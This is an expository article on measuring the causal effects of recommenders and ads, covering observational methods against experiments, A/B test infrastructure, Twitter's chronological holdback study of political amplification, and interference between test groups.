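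The results are in terms of lift, which is the percentage by which the ad raised the rate of some action among people who saw it. If 1,000 of them would have bought the product without the ad and 1,050 did, the lift is 5%.

| Median lift | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
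| Late steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The matching method sorts users into 100 bands by their estimated chance of seeing the ad, then compares users in the same band who did and didn't see it.

Double machine learning trains two models. One predicts how likely a user with features X is to see the ad, e(X). The other predicts how likely that user is to buy without seeing it, g(X). In its standard form, the estimated effect on people who saw the ad is

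τ̂ = (1/N₁) · { Σ_saw [Yᵢ − g(Xᵢ)] − Σ_not [e(Xᵢ) / (1 − e(Xᵢ))] · [Yᵢ − g(Xᵢ)] }

Here N₁ is the number of people who saw the ad, Yᵢ is 1 if user *i* bought, and the two sums run over people who did and did not see it. Suppose 1.4% of those who saw the ad bought, and the model predicted that 1.0% would have bought without it, which suggests an effect of 0.4 percentage points. Suppose the model also predicted 1.0% for the people who didn't see the ad, weighted to resemble those who did, but 1.3% bought. Its predictions for them were 0.3 points too low, and subtracting this error leaves an effect of 0.1 points.

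The errors of the two models multiply, so small errors in both have little effect on the estimate. Each model predicts only for users outside its training data, which stops overfitting from distorting the estimate. But the method assumes ignorability, and the second sum cannot correct for differences that X doesn't capture.

Double machine learning did better than matching, but its estimates still differed significantly from the experimental estimates for about three-quarters of the 1,673 outcomes. For between 16% and 21% of outcomes, depending on the stage, it did not improve on the raw comparison. Gordon and colleagues note that an advertiser might make the same decision with a biased estimate as with a correct one. However, this depends on whether both estimates fall on the same side of the break-even point. If an ad breaks even at a lift of 10% and the true lift is 5%, an advertiser with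 an estimate of 24% would keep running it at a loss.

Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the model. To reach a user, an ad must enter an auction while that user is on Facebook, beat the other ads competing at that moment, and appear somewhere the user scrolls to. Facebook's stored data described the users, mostly as of the Sunday before the campaign, but not the individual auctions. Facebook keeps updating its predictions during a campaign, so two people who looked identical on that Sunday might be treated very differently by Thursday. Storing the details of billions of auctions a day would be expensive, and the researchers doubt that a company could justify the cost when it can run experiments instead.

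Some evidence supports this diagnosis. The paper cites a 2021 study whose author bought ads through a purpose-built bidding system, logged every bid, and got an estimate that matched the result of a randomised test. In the Facebook data, models that predicted purchases better didn't reliably give more accurate estimates of the ads' effects. But nobody has rerun the 663 comparisons with auction data, so the diagnosis remains a conjecture.

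### From ads to feeds

A feed selects posts for people in much the same way, by predicting who will respond, so the same kind of bias is likely. The errors may well be smaller, though, because feed ranking doesn't involve rival bids or advertisers' budgets. Ads also have tiny effects on late steps such as buying, about 0.02 percentage points in the median experiment, so even a slight bias can be much larger than the effect.

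Eckles and Bakshy made a comparison on Facebook's News Feed itself. For a small random share of user-link pairs, Facebook hid posts in which a friend had shared the link. Users who saw such a post went on to share the link 0.130% of the time, against 0.019% when Facebook hid it, which makes them 6.8 times as likely to share. The team then replaced the randomised control group with 677 million ordinary cases in which a user had not seen a friend share the link, and adjusted for different sets of covariates:

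| Adjusted for | Times as likely to share |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.5 |
| Age and gender | about 22 |
| Also friends, time on Facebook, posts and general link sharing | 20.0 |
| Also past shares from the same website | 8.8 |
| Also past shares from 3,703 other websites | 7.4 |
| Randomised experiment | 6.8 |

The covariates in the third row, which resemble those in the Twitter study, removed little of the bias, whereas a single record of closely related past behaviour removed most of it. This suggests that a shortage of good measurements explains at least part of the failure at Twitter.

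However, the method needs data on past behaviour. For the fifth of websites that were least popular before the experiment, every adjusted estimate remained badly biased because hardly anyone had shared anything from them. A new feature or a new kind of post would raise the same difficulty.

The size of the error also depends on whether the effect is expressed as a ratio or a difference. The unadjusted ratio of 28.5 is 320% too high, but the unadjusted difference in sharing rates is 0.126 percentage points, only 13% above the experimental figure of 0.111. The ratio has a much larger error because it divides by a very small baseline, and lifts are sensitive in the same way. A platform that wants to know how many extra shares a post causes might find even the unadjusted difference accurate enough.

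This evidence concerns the effect of one post on whether someone shares one link. To estimate how a whole ranking policy affects people's mood or political views, analysts would need equally good records of past mood or views, which engagement logs don't contain.

### Do newer methods do better?

The most recent comparison comes from Microsoft and again involves user choice. In December 2022 the company switched on a new Windows feature for a random group of computers, while other users could turn it on themselves. In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, Young and Dillon (2026) looked at two measures of computer performance: one that the feature was meant to change, and a general one that it happened to affect slightly.

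On the general measure, the observational estimates worked. All five methods, from plain regression to a version of double machine learning, gave ranges that included the experimental answer. This took some care:

- The team dropped the third of computers that had the least overlap, nearly all of them very unlikely to have the feature.
- They tuned each prediction model by testing it on data it had not seen.
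- They averaged 50 versions of each model, since a single run depends on how the computer happens to split the data.

Tuning mattered a lot. With the worst-fitting models, double machine learning did no better than the raw comparison. This slightly weakens the case that only the data were to blame at Facebook, because Gordon and colleagues tuned their models on a sample of the experiments, then used the same settings for all of them.

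No method recovered the true figure for the targeted measure. The best methods estimated a fall of 54%, when the true fall was 43%. Young and Dillon suspect a missing confounder, since the recorded traits hardly predicted this outcome among people who had the feature. The people, the choice they faced and the statistical methods were the same for both measures, so observational methods can work even when users choose for themselves. The Catch-22 is too strong as a general rule, but the Windows results offer little reassurance to an analyst who has no experiment to show which outcome was estimated accurately.

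Sensitivity analysis, a common safeguard, was misleading here. It measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain away an effect. For the general measure, the confounder would need to account for only 1.3% of the remaining variation in both the outcome and the use of the feature, compared with 75% for the targeted measure. This made the estimate for the general measure look fragile, but it was right, and the estimate for the targeted measure was wrong. The analysis tests whether the true effect might be zero, and a large effect can pass easily even if the estimate is off by a quarter.

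For the targeted measure, the observational data correctly ranked groups of computers by how strongly the feature affected them, even though the estimate was too large for every group. That ranking could be enough for a company deciding whom to offer a costly feature first.

Young and Dillon also tried their approach on LaLonde's problem. With controls drawn from one survey, the estimated gain in earnings ranged from about $1,100 to $2,400, compared with $1,761 in the experiment. With controls from another survey, three methods gave a gain of around $1,000 and matching gave a loss of about $1,300, compared with an experimental gain of $1,775. Newer methods therefore do better than older ones, mainly because they make fuller use of the data, but they cannot correct for a confounder that nobody recorded.

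Companies still rely on observational estimates where experiments are hard to run. *Causal Predictive Optimization and Generation for Business AI* (2025) describes a LinkedIn system that recommends customer accounts to sales staff. The team found a randomised test difficult, so they compared how recommended and other accounts changed between the six months before launch and the six months after. They report a clear improvement. This method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. Without an experiment, it is hard to know how far to trust the estimate, especially when a recommender has picked the accounts.

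### Natural experiments and instrumental variables

Besides adjusting for recorded traits, researchers can use observational data by finding an instrumental variable. This is something that changes who sees a recommendation, is unrelated to what those people want, and affects the outcome only through the recommendation. Random assignment in the Twitter experiments was also an instrumental variable, since it changed who had the feature and presumably did nothing else. Whether the instrument is randomly assigned or found in observational data, researchers estimate the effect of exposure by dividing the instrument's effect on the outcome by its effect on exposure.

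The instrument in a natural experiment is an event that no researcher arranged, which in the Amazon study was a sudden surge of visits to a product's page. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* counts a surge when a page's visits in a day are at least five times each of its daily median, the previous day's total and the previous week's daily average. The browsing logs contained 4,774 such surges.

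The researchers could use only some of the surges. When the writer George Saunders appeared on a television show in 2013, many people visited the Amazon page for his new book, and some clicked through to his older ones. But the show may have made people want all of his books, so they might have searched for the older ones anyway. The researchers therefore kept a surge only if direct visits to the recommended products varied over the week by no more than 30% of the size of the surge, which left 4,314 surges.

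Among these, each 100 extra visits caused about 3 extra clicks on recommendations. Suppose a page gets 100 visits and 12 clicks on its recommendations on an ordinary day. At the same rate, the recommendations cause at most 3 of the 12 clicks, and the other 9 people would have reached the product another way. This reasoning underlies the finding that at least 75% of recommendation clicks would probably have happened anyway.

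The method assumes that when direct visits to the recommended book are flat, demand for it is flat too. This could fail because someone who arrives during a surge and already wants that book may click on the recommendation instead of visiting the book's page directly. This would make recommendations look more powerful than they are, so the "at least" would still hold.

Other errors could instead make recommendations look too weak. People who come for a one-day bargain, for example, may ignore recommendations more than ordinary visitors do. The researchers found few signs of this. Deal websites accounted for only about 3% of visits to ebooks during surges, and the prices of 30 products they checked by hand had not noticeably changed. They also acknowledge that requiring direct visits to stay flat favours products with less interesting recommendations, which lowers the click rate. The 75% is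 therefore a minimum only if visitors during surges respond to recommendations much as other visitors do.

The researchers had no Amazon experiment to check their estimate against. The closest they found was a month-long test at a Latin American shopping site, which randomly showed or withheld recommendations for 600,000 users. The recommendations raised page views per user by 5% to 9%, close to the 8% of visits that the Amazon estimate implies for the whole site. The agreement is encouraging, although the test was run on a different site.

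Researchers can also use chance variation that platforms already produce. Saha and Chandrasekharan describe a study of the gaming platform Roblox that used leftover randomness in which server a player joins to examine the effects of civil conversation. Civil servers may differ in other ways too, so the study still needed an assumption about what else varied. Gordon and colleagues mention that platforms randomly leave some advertisers out of some ad auctions to make their budgets last, which gives analysts real chance variation without a new experiment. Existing variation can answer only some questions, however. Budget rules can show the effect of a few more or fewer ads, but a company that wants to know the effect of a completely new ranking policy has to test it on users.

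## How a platform builds and runs randomised tests of its recommender

To test a new ranking policy on its users, a platform has to choose who gets it, keep giving it to the same people, record what they do and compare them with a control group. Large companies run hundreds or thousands of these tests at a time, so they build permanent software to run them.

### Assigning users by hashing

When someone opens the app, the platform has a few milliseconds to decide which version to show. *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (Li, Jamkhande and colleagues, 2022) lists three requirements for assigning users to versions. Assignment must be fast, because the service may receive hundreds of thousands of requests a second. Assignments in one test must be independent of those in other tests. Users must stay in the same group when they come back or when the test expands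 to more people.

Platforms often assign users to groups with a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The platform joins the name of the test to the user's ID, hashes the result, divides the hash by 100 and keeps the remainder. This puts every user in a bucket from 0 to 99. If buckets 0 to 4 get the new policy and buckets 5 to 9 are the control group, each group has about 5% of users. Any server can work out a user's bucket on the next visit, so the platform doesn't have to store a list of who is in which group.

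Engineers call the added text a salt. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014), which describes Facebook's PlanOut software, gives the example "user_signup.my_exp.button_color.42", where 42 is the user's ID. Without a salt, user 42 would be put in the same bucket in every test. The people in buckets 0 to 4 would then get every new feature at once, and nobody could tell which feature had changed their behaviour.

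The ID has to be stable. Microsoft's experimentation team warns that people who visit a website without an account can clear their cookies and then be assigned to the other version. Each group then contains people who have used both versions, which makes the measured difference too small.

### Running many tests at once

Zhao and Schultzberg report that 58 teams at Spotify ran 520 experiments in one year on the mobile app's home page alone. If each had lasted two weeks, about 20 would have been running at any time. If those tests had not shared any users, each would have had at most 5% of the page's users.

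Platforms therefore let tests overlap. *Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure* (Tang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2010) describes Google's system for doing this. Engineers sort tests into layers. A user can be in only one test per layer but in several layers at once, and the system randomises users afresh in each layer, as *Covariance Estimation and its Application in Large-Scale Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) explains. Engineers put tests that would clash in the same layer, so that no user is in both. For example, if one test made the text grey and another made the background the same grey, anyone in both would see a blank page.

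Suppose one layer gives half of all users a new ranking policy, and another gives half of all users new thumbnails. About half the people with each ranking will have the new thumbnails, so the effect of the thumbnails cancels out on average when the platform compares the two rankings.

The result can still mislead if the two changes affect each other. If the new ranking adds 2 minutes a day with the old thumbnails and 4 minutes with the new ones, the test will show an average of 3 minutes. If the company then drops the new thumbnails, launching the new ranking will add only 2.

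### Logging assignment and exposure

The platform logs which version each user was due to get, and also whether the user reached the point where the versions differ.

Analysts can use the first log to check the group sizes. If a test splits a million users evenly, each group should be within about 1,000 of 500,000. A split of 498,000 to 502,000 would happen by chance only about once in 16,000 tests, so something has probably broken. Perhaps the new version crashes on old phones before it can log anything, so users with those phones are missing from its group. Analysts call such an imbalance a sample ratio mismatch. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) warns that it is extremely difficult to repair the data afterwards.

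Logging whether the two policies would give a user different feeds can greatly reduce the number of users a test needs. Suppose a new policy changes the feed for only 10% of people and shifts their viewing by 0.1 standard deviations. Averaged over everyone, the effect is 0.01 standard deviations, and a test would need about 160,000 users per group to detect it. Comparing only the affected people takes about 1,600 per group, which means assigning 16,000 users to each group. For this comparison, the platform has to know which control users would have had a different feed under the new policy. It can find out by running both policies for every user in the test and recording whether the lists differ, which takes extra computing.

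Restricting the comparison in this way is safe only if the version does not influence who counts as affected. Advertisers' A/B tests on Meta's platforms do not meet this condition. Meta randomly decides which of two ads each user may see, but its algorithm then delivers each ad to the people it expects to respond. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, most of whom work for Meta, examined 181,890 of these tests in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025). In 22% of their comparisons, the people who saw one ad differed on a trait from those who saw the other by more than 0.2 standard deviations. In Meta's other kind of test, which has a no-ad control group, the figure was 0.16%. An ad in the first kind of test may therefore win because the algorithm showed it to more receptive people. Advertisers may be happy to measure the ad and its audience together,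 but a psychologist who wants to compare two messages cannot use the result.

### Metrics and guardrails

Before Netflix rebuilt its testing system, many teams measured success in their own way and got conflicting numbers. Data scientists now define each metric once, in shared code. Diamantopoulos and colleagues explain that anyone who wants to change a definition can first apply the new one to hundreds of finished tests and see which results would have changed.

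A test usually has one or two main metrics and several guardrails, which are metrics that the new version must not harm. Zhao and Schultzberg give the example of a recommender that plays only songs people already love. Listening time would go up at first, but people would discover less music and end up less satisfied. A guardrail on discovery could catch this early.

Checking more metrics also produces more false alarms. If a new version has no effect and a team checks 20 unrelated metrics at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will look significant. Teams can limit this by naming the main metric before the test begins.

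### How many users a test needs

Suppose an outcome has a standard deviation of σ, which measures how much users differ from each other, and each group has *n* users. The typical chance error in the difference between the groups, known as the standard error, is then σ√(2/n). At the usual 5% level, a result is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a test to pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true effect δ must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

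δ = (1.96 + 0.84) · σ√(2/n)

Solving for *n* gives

n = 2 · 2.8² · σ²/δ² ≈ 16σ²/δ²

*All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) describes this as a widely adopted rule of thumb. If weekly viewing has a standard deviation of 5 hours, an effect of half an hour is 0.1 standard deviations, and detecting it requires 1,600 users per group. An effect of 6 minutes is 0.02 standard deviations, and detecting it requires 40,000 users per group. Across 100 million users, even 6 minutes each adds up to 10 million hours a week.

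A test with too few users can produce misleading estimates as well as miss real effects. With only 1,600 users per group, the standard error is about 0.035 standard deviations, so an estimate has to exceed 0.069 in either direction to be significant. If the true effect is 0.02, the test has about a 9% chance of a significant result, and any such result will either be at least about 3.5 times the true effect or have the wrong sign.

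A big platform can find 40,000 users much more easily than it can collect 40,000 survey answers. Suppose 60% of users say their time on the app was well spent. The standard deviation of these yes-or-no answers is √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49, so an effect of 0.02 standard deviations is about one percentage point. If 1% of users answer the survey, a platform needs 4 million users in each group to detect a one-point change. Researchers who recruit 1,600 people per group can reliably detect only changes of about five points. If they find no significant effect on well-being, there may still be one that matters a great deal across a whole platform.

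Analysts can get more out of the same number of users by looking at what those users did before the test. Much of the noise in weekly viewing comes from lasting differences between heavy and light users. CUPED (Controlled experiment Using Pre-Experiment Data), the method that Deng, Xu and colleagues propose in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, removes part of this noise. It corrects each group's average Ȳ₁ for how far the group's earlier average X̄₁ was from the average of all users, X̄:

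Ỹ₁ = Ȳ₁ − θ(X̄₁ − X̄), where θ = cov(Y, X)/var(X)

Suppose the group with the new policy averages 8.3 hours during the test and the control group 8.1. The week before, they averaged 8.1 and 7.9. With θ = 0.7, CUPED subtracts 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 hours from the gap, leaving 0.06. Most of the apparent benefit came from a chance difference between the groups that existed before the test. The adjusted estimate is still right on average because random assignment gives the groups equal histories on average, but X has to be measured before the test, when the new policy could not have affected it.

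*Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (2026) derives that this multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between past and present behaviour. A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the number of users a test needs, while a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 9%. At Bing, Deng and colleagues cut the variance by about half.

*Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) points out that in many tests the earlier data don't exist or don't correlate with the metric. There are no earlier data for new users or for most survey questions. To use CUPED on well-being, a platform would have to survey the same people twice, and some would not answer the second time. The method therefore helps most with engagement, which is already the easiest outcome to measure.

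### Raising traffic in stages

A cautious platform first gives a new policy to perhaps 1% of users, in case it crashes or does obvious harm. The platform then expands the test to a larger share of users, collects enough data to make a decision, and either launches the policy or withdraws it. If users are assigned by hashing, engineers only have to add buckets to expand the test, and everyone already in it stays in the same group.

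Analysts can get the wrong result if they pool data from stages with different shares of users on the new version. Suppose two versions are equally good, and people with either one watch for 1 hour on Friday and 2 hours on Saturday. Out of 1,000 users, 100 have the new version on Friday and 500 have it on Saturday, and the rest have the old one. Averaged over both days, the new version gets (100 × 1 + 500 × 2)/600 = 1.83 hours per user per day, and the old one gets (900 × 1 + 500 × 2)/1,400 = 1.36. The new version seems better because most of its data come from Saturday, when people watch more. Comparing the versions within each day and then averaging the differences gives the correct difference of zero.

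The same problem affects multi-armed bandits, which are algorithms that keep shifting users towards whichever version is doing best. Fewer people get a bad version this way, but Spotify doesn't use bandits for experiments. Zhao and Schultzberg explain that most bandits optimise a single metric, whereas their teams need to watch several. Some bandits balance several goals, but teams would have to specify in advance how much each goal matters. Bandits also learn quickly only when results arrive quickly, and Spotify cares about outcomes such as whether people are still listening several weeks later. These objections are weaker for news headlines, for example, which get most of their clicks within hours.

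Spotify uses contextual bandits, which choose a version for each person based on traits such as age and past listening, but it treats them as recommenders. The company keeps its recommenders and its testing tools on separate systems because recommenders need many kinds of models and fresh data about each user, while the testing tools have to let hundreds of teams run simple, reliable comparisons. Zhao and Schultzberg argue that a combined system would either become enormous or limit how good the recommendations could be. The separation also keeps the logic of a test clear. Spotify still has to test a bandit by comparing people who have it with people who don't.

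### Analysing and deciding

Netflix's software uses one procedure for every statistical method. It fits a model to the test results, predicts each user's outcome with the new version and with the old one, and takes the difference between the two average predictions. In the simplest case, the predictions are the two group averages. A data scientist who wants a different method only has to write the code that fits the model and makes the predictions. Diamantopoulos and colleagues mention a method that measures the effect on the most engaged viewers instead of the average viewer.

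A team that checks the results every day and stops as soon as they are significant is more likely to mistake chance variation for a real effect. Ten evenly spaced checks raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 19%. To avoid this, the team can either fix the length of the test in advance or use a stricter threshold that allows for repeated checks.

### Novelty, long-run outcomes and holdbacks

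A two-week test measures a policy's effects only over those two weeks. Users may click on a new row of suggestions out of curiosity and then ignore it, which analysts call a novelty effect. The opposite also happens, when people dislike a rearranged screen until they get used to it. Plotting the effect for each day since users first saw the change can reveal either pattern, but not what will happen after the test ends.

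Companies often use a short-term stand-in, or surrogate, for the outcome they care about. A film service that wants people to renew next year might look at how many days they watch in the first fortnight. If renewals rose by 2 percentage points for each extra day per fortnight in past tests, the service would expect a new policy that adds 0.1 days to raise renewals by 0.2 percentage points.

This prediction assumes that the policy affects renewals only through the number of days people watch, and that the old relationship between days watched and renewals still holds. Pushier notifications could easily break the first assumption by bringing people back this week but annoying them into cancelling in the spring. The best way to check a stand-in is to follow the users in past tests long enough to see the real outcome.

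To measure effects that build up slowly, or the combined effect of many launches, a platform can use a holdback, a small random group that stays on the old version long after everyone else has changed. But engineers have to keep the old system working, and people in the group get a product that the company thinks is worse, which raises the question of whether they agreed to it. If more people leave while on the old version, the remaining users in the two groups are no longer comparable. Analysts then have to include those who left, for example by counting their hours of use as zero.

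### Twitter's chronological holdback

When Twitter introduced its personalised timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts worldwide on a chronological feed as a control group. It put another 4% in a treatment group with the ordinary personalised timeline, and randomly added new accounts to the two groups as people created them. By 2020 the control group included nearly 2 million daily users.

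Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used this holdback to study whose posts the ranking favours. They defined the reach of a set of tweets as the number of people who encountered at least one of them, with at least half of the tweet on screen for half a second. The amplification ratio compares reach in the two groups:

amplification = (share of treatment group reached / share of control group reached) − 1

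If a party's tweets reach 20% of people with the personalised timeline and 10% of people with the chronological one, their amplification is 100%.

The team applied this to 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. In every country except Germany, the ranking amplified the main right-wing party significantly more than the main left-wing one. Amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals in Canada, and 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour in the UK. Parties on the far left and far right were generally amplified less than moderate parties in the same country.

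When the team calculated the ratio for each politician separately, it found no significant association with party. The results for individuals and parties can differ because politicians share readers. Suppose two politicians in party A reach the same 10 people on the chronological timeline, and with ranking they each reach 20 people, with no overlap. Two politicians in party B each reach 10 people on the chronological timeline, with no overlap, and with ranking they both reach the same 20. Every politician's reach has doubled, but party A now reaches 40 people instead of 10, while party B still reaches 20. A claim that Twitter's algorithm favoured the right therefore depends on whether it refers to a party's total audience or the typical politician's.

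The experiment could not isolate the control group from the ranking. Its members saw tweets that people in the treatment group had shared, and they still got algorithmic search results, notifications and suggested accounts to follow. Huszár and colleagues expect the contact between groups to make their figures too low. Twitter had also used differences between the two groups to improve the ranking, which is partly why the treatment changed over the years.

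In *The Myth of "The Algorithm"*, a 2023 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich call the Twitter study the best example so far of measuring amplification on a real platform, but they argue that no baseline is neutral, including the chronological feed. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, and earlier recommendations influenced which accounts those are. If a platform has promoted certain people for years, they will have more followers and do well in a chronological feed too, so the comparison misses part of the advantage the platform gave them.

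Lum and Lazovich illustrate this with a simulation of 100 accounts. In each round, every account posts a random number, and the algorithm shows it the posts closest to its own, with a boost for some favoured accounts. An account has a 5% chance of following each account it sees. After 50 rounds, the researchers measure amplification against a chronological feed. If the boost has been there from the start, they find no amplification, however large the boost is. If a large boost begins only after the 50 rounds, the favoured accounts get about four times as many views as in the chronological feed.

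This objection applies only partly to Twitter's holdback. In the simulation, both feeds use the same network of followers, which formed under the biased ranking. People in Twitter's control group had never had the personalised timeline, so it had not directly influenced whom they followed. If the timeline had led people in the treatment group to follow more right-wing politicians, that would count as amplification in the study. But Twitter's account suggestions and search results influenced both groups, as did the fame that some accounts had gained from years of ranking. The ratio leaves out any advantage that these influences gave to particular accounts.

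Chronological order also has biases. As Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) explain in *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?*, it rewards accounts that post often and has no defence against spam. It would be useless on YouTube or Spotify, where it would list every new upload. Researchers can choose another baseline, such as the platform's previous algorithm. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* uses the share of all friends' tweets that appear on a user's screen. If a user sees 10% of their friends' tweets but 15% of those from one group of friends, that group's amplification is 50%. This baseline doesn't reward frequent posting, but it still depends on whom the user follows.

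The comparison is still meaningful because the holdback measures how the personalised timeline changed what people saw relative to one specific alternative, even if that alternative isn't neutral. For harmful posts, Lum and Lazovich suggest dropping the baseline and counting how many people see them.

### A sleep reminder that kept people up

A platform can also learn about lasting effects by following both groups after a test ends. Luo, Yao and Zhang did this with a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026). Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips of under 30 seconds telling viewers it was late and they should go to bed. For eight days in spring 2022, the platform added a small bonus to these clips' scores for a random 10% of its users, but only between 1 and 5 a.m. and only until one clip had appeared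 in a user's feed. The researchers analysed 100,000 of these users and 100,000 from the control group.

About 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. The treatment group spent 14.75% *more* time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more time overall. Among people who never opened the app during those hours, usage did not differ between the two groups, which suggests that the randomisation worked.

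The researchers divide the campaign's effect on late-night use by the 16.2-point difference in exposure, as in an instrumental-variable analysis. They estimate that a reminder raised late-night use by 93% among people who received one because of the campaign. That percentage is probably too high, because it compares the extra time with the average late-night use of all users, about a third of whom never opened the app at night during the campaign. The people who received reminders were night users whose usage was already higher, so the increase was probably a smaller share of their normal use.

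The effects outlasted the campaign, which a team would have missed if it had measured use only while the campaign ran. Overall use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks and then returned to normal. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from the campaign. It had been showing some people too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The bonus put a clip in front of them, they responded, and the recommender adjusted their feeds. In the following eight weeks, the share of recommendations for games was 3.9% larger than in the control group, and the share for books was 2.4% smaller. Topics that celebrity fans already tended to watch generally gained the most. Viewing of live streams, to which the campaign's ranking change did not apply, stayed the same, so the reminders don't seem to have made people fonder of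 the app overall.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that usage rose. The recommender should have had the most to learn about people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. Their feeds did appear to change most, but the differences between groups with different past exposure were not statistically significant. The reminders may also have led some people to stay up later and form a habit. Their feeds would then fill with whatever people like to watch at 3 a.m., perhaps including games, even if the recommender had not detected a hidden interest in celebrities. Another experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by showing the reminders to everyone in the treatment group but excluding a random half's responses from the recommender's training data.

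## When one user's treatment affects another user

The analysis of the sleep reminders assumed that they affected only the people in the treatment group. But if the recommender learned from those people's responses, it could also have changed the feeds of similar people in the control group. This is called interference, and it breaks the assumption that lets a company estimate the total treatment effect from an A/B test. A bigger test doesn't help, because its control group is just as exposed to interference.

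On a recommender platform, interference can come from contact between users, competition between items or sellers, creators who adapt to what ranks well, and algorithms trained on shared data.

### Contact between users

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adults a message at the top of their News Feed. It encouraged them to vote, linked to a list of polling places, and showed an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. Facebook randomly assigned another 611,000 people to get the message without the pictures and 613,000 to get no message. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, matched 6.3 million of these users to public voting records.

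Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who got the message with pictures than among those who got no message. Without the pictures, the message made no difference. The team estimates that the message directly produced about 60,000 extra votes.

This comparison leaves out any influence between friends. Because 98% of users got the message with pictures, nearly all the friends of someone in the control group had seen it. If your sister rings to say she has just voted, you may vote too, whichever group you are in. Calls like hers raise turnout in both groups, so the 0.39-point difference doesn't include their effect.

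To measure this influence, Bond and colleagues compared the friends of people who got the message with the friends of people in the control group. Each close friend who got the message made a person 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. "Close" meant the fifth of friendships with the most interaction on Facebook, about ten per user. Other friends had no detectable effect on voting. Close friends added about 280,000 votes, more than four times the direct effect.

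Both estimates are uncertain. The direct effect has a standard error of 0.17 points, so the true figure behind the estimate of 60,000 could plausibly be anywhere from about 10,000 to 110,000. To test the effect of friends, the team kept the friendship network fixed and repeatedly shuffled who had received the message. These shuffles usually produced effects between −0.181 and 0.174 points by chance, and the observed effect of 0.224 is not far outside that range.

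A repeat during the 2012 presidential election makes the finding more believable. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, estimated a direct effect of 0.24 points after adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010, though the effect was not statistically significant without the adjustment. Each close friend who got a banner at the top of the feed added another 0.10 points, and this time the result was outside the range of 99% of the shuffles. With a stricter definition of closeness that gave people about five close friends each, the estimates were 90,000 votes directly and 180,000 through friends.

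### Competition between items

Suppose a viewer watches 20 videos a day, ten from each half of a platform's creators. The platform boosts one half, and the viewer now watches 12 of their videos and 8 of the others'. In a test that compares the two halves, the boost appears to raise views by 50%. But if every creator got the same boost, the ranking would not change and the viewer would still watch ten from each half, so the total treatment effect is zero.

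The same problem affects price tests. In *Prioritized Ranking Experimental Design Using Recommender Systems in Two-Sided Platforms*, Habibi, Khanalizadeh and Ziaeian (2025) simulated a price rise on a hotel booking site, using a model fitted to Expedia searches. Raising the price of every hotel cut the share of searches that ended in a booking by 5.0 percentage points. A simple test that raised prices at a random quarter of hotels estimated the drop at 9.1 points. The test overstated the drop because some travellers who avoided the hotels with raised prices booked a cheaper one from the same list, which lowered bookings in one group and raised them in the other.

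Advertisers with fixed budgets create a similar problem. If a new ad system spends a budget faster in the treatment group, less is left for the control group. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work at LinkedIn in which the resulting bias reached 230% of the effect.

A marketplace that can randomise only one side, buyers or sellers, can reduce the bias by randomising whichever is scarcer, according to *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* (2026). The larger side has more people to compare, but the extra people add little precision because the number of sales depends on the scarcer side.

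### Creators who adapt

Creators learn what gets attention and make more of it. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking can therefore change what content is available on a platform, even if it has little short-term effect on what individual viewers believe.

An ordinary A/B test, like a reweighted log, would almost completely miss how writers react to a change in the feed. If a platform tests a feed that doubles the reach of angry posts on 1% of viewers, an angry writer's total reach rises by only 1%, too little to notice. Even if some writers reacted by writing angrier posts, people in both groups would see those posts, so comparing the groups would miss most of the change.

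Clementson argues this but does not measure how strongly creators react. The same reasoning could apply to a feed that rewards careful explanations. Its benefits might not show up in a one-month test, but only after writers had adapted.

### Algorithms that train on shared data

Two algorithms in a test can affect each other through their training data, even if users never interact and creators never react. Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, gives the example of a video app that ranks videos by a weighted sum of two predictions: whether the viewer will finish the video, and how long they will watch. The new version puts more weight on watching time, so it recommends more long videos. The app then trains its prediction models on data from both test groups, which now contain more long videos. This changes the predictions, and therefore the recommendations,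 for both groups.

Jeunen (2023) points out in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* that most companies train on pooled data like this. Keeping records in one database is simpler, and splitting them would leave each model with less training data. Companies also often care more about improving a metric than about measuring each improvement accurately.

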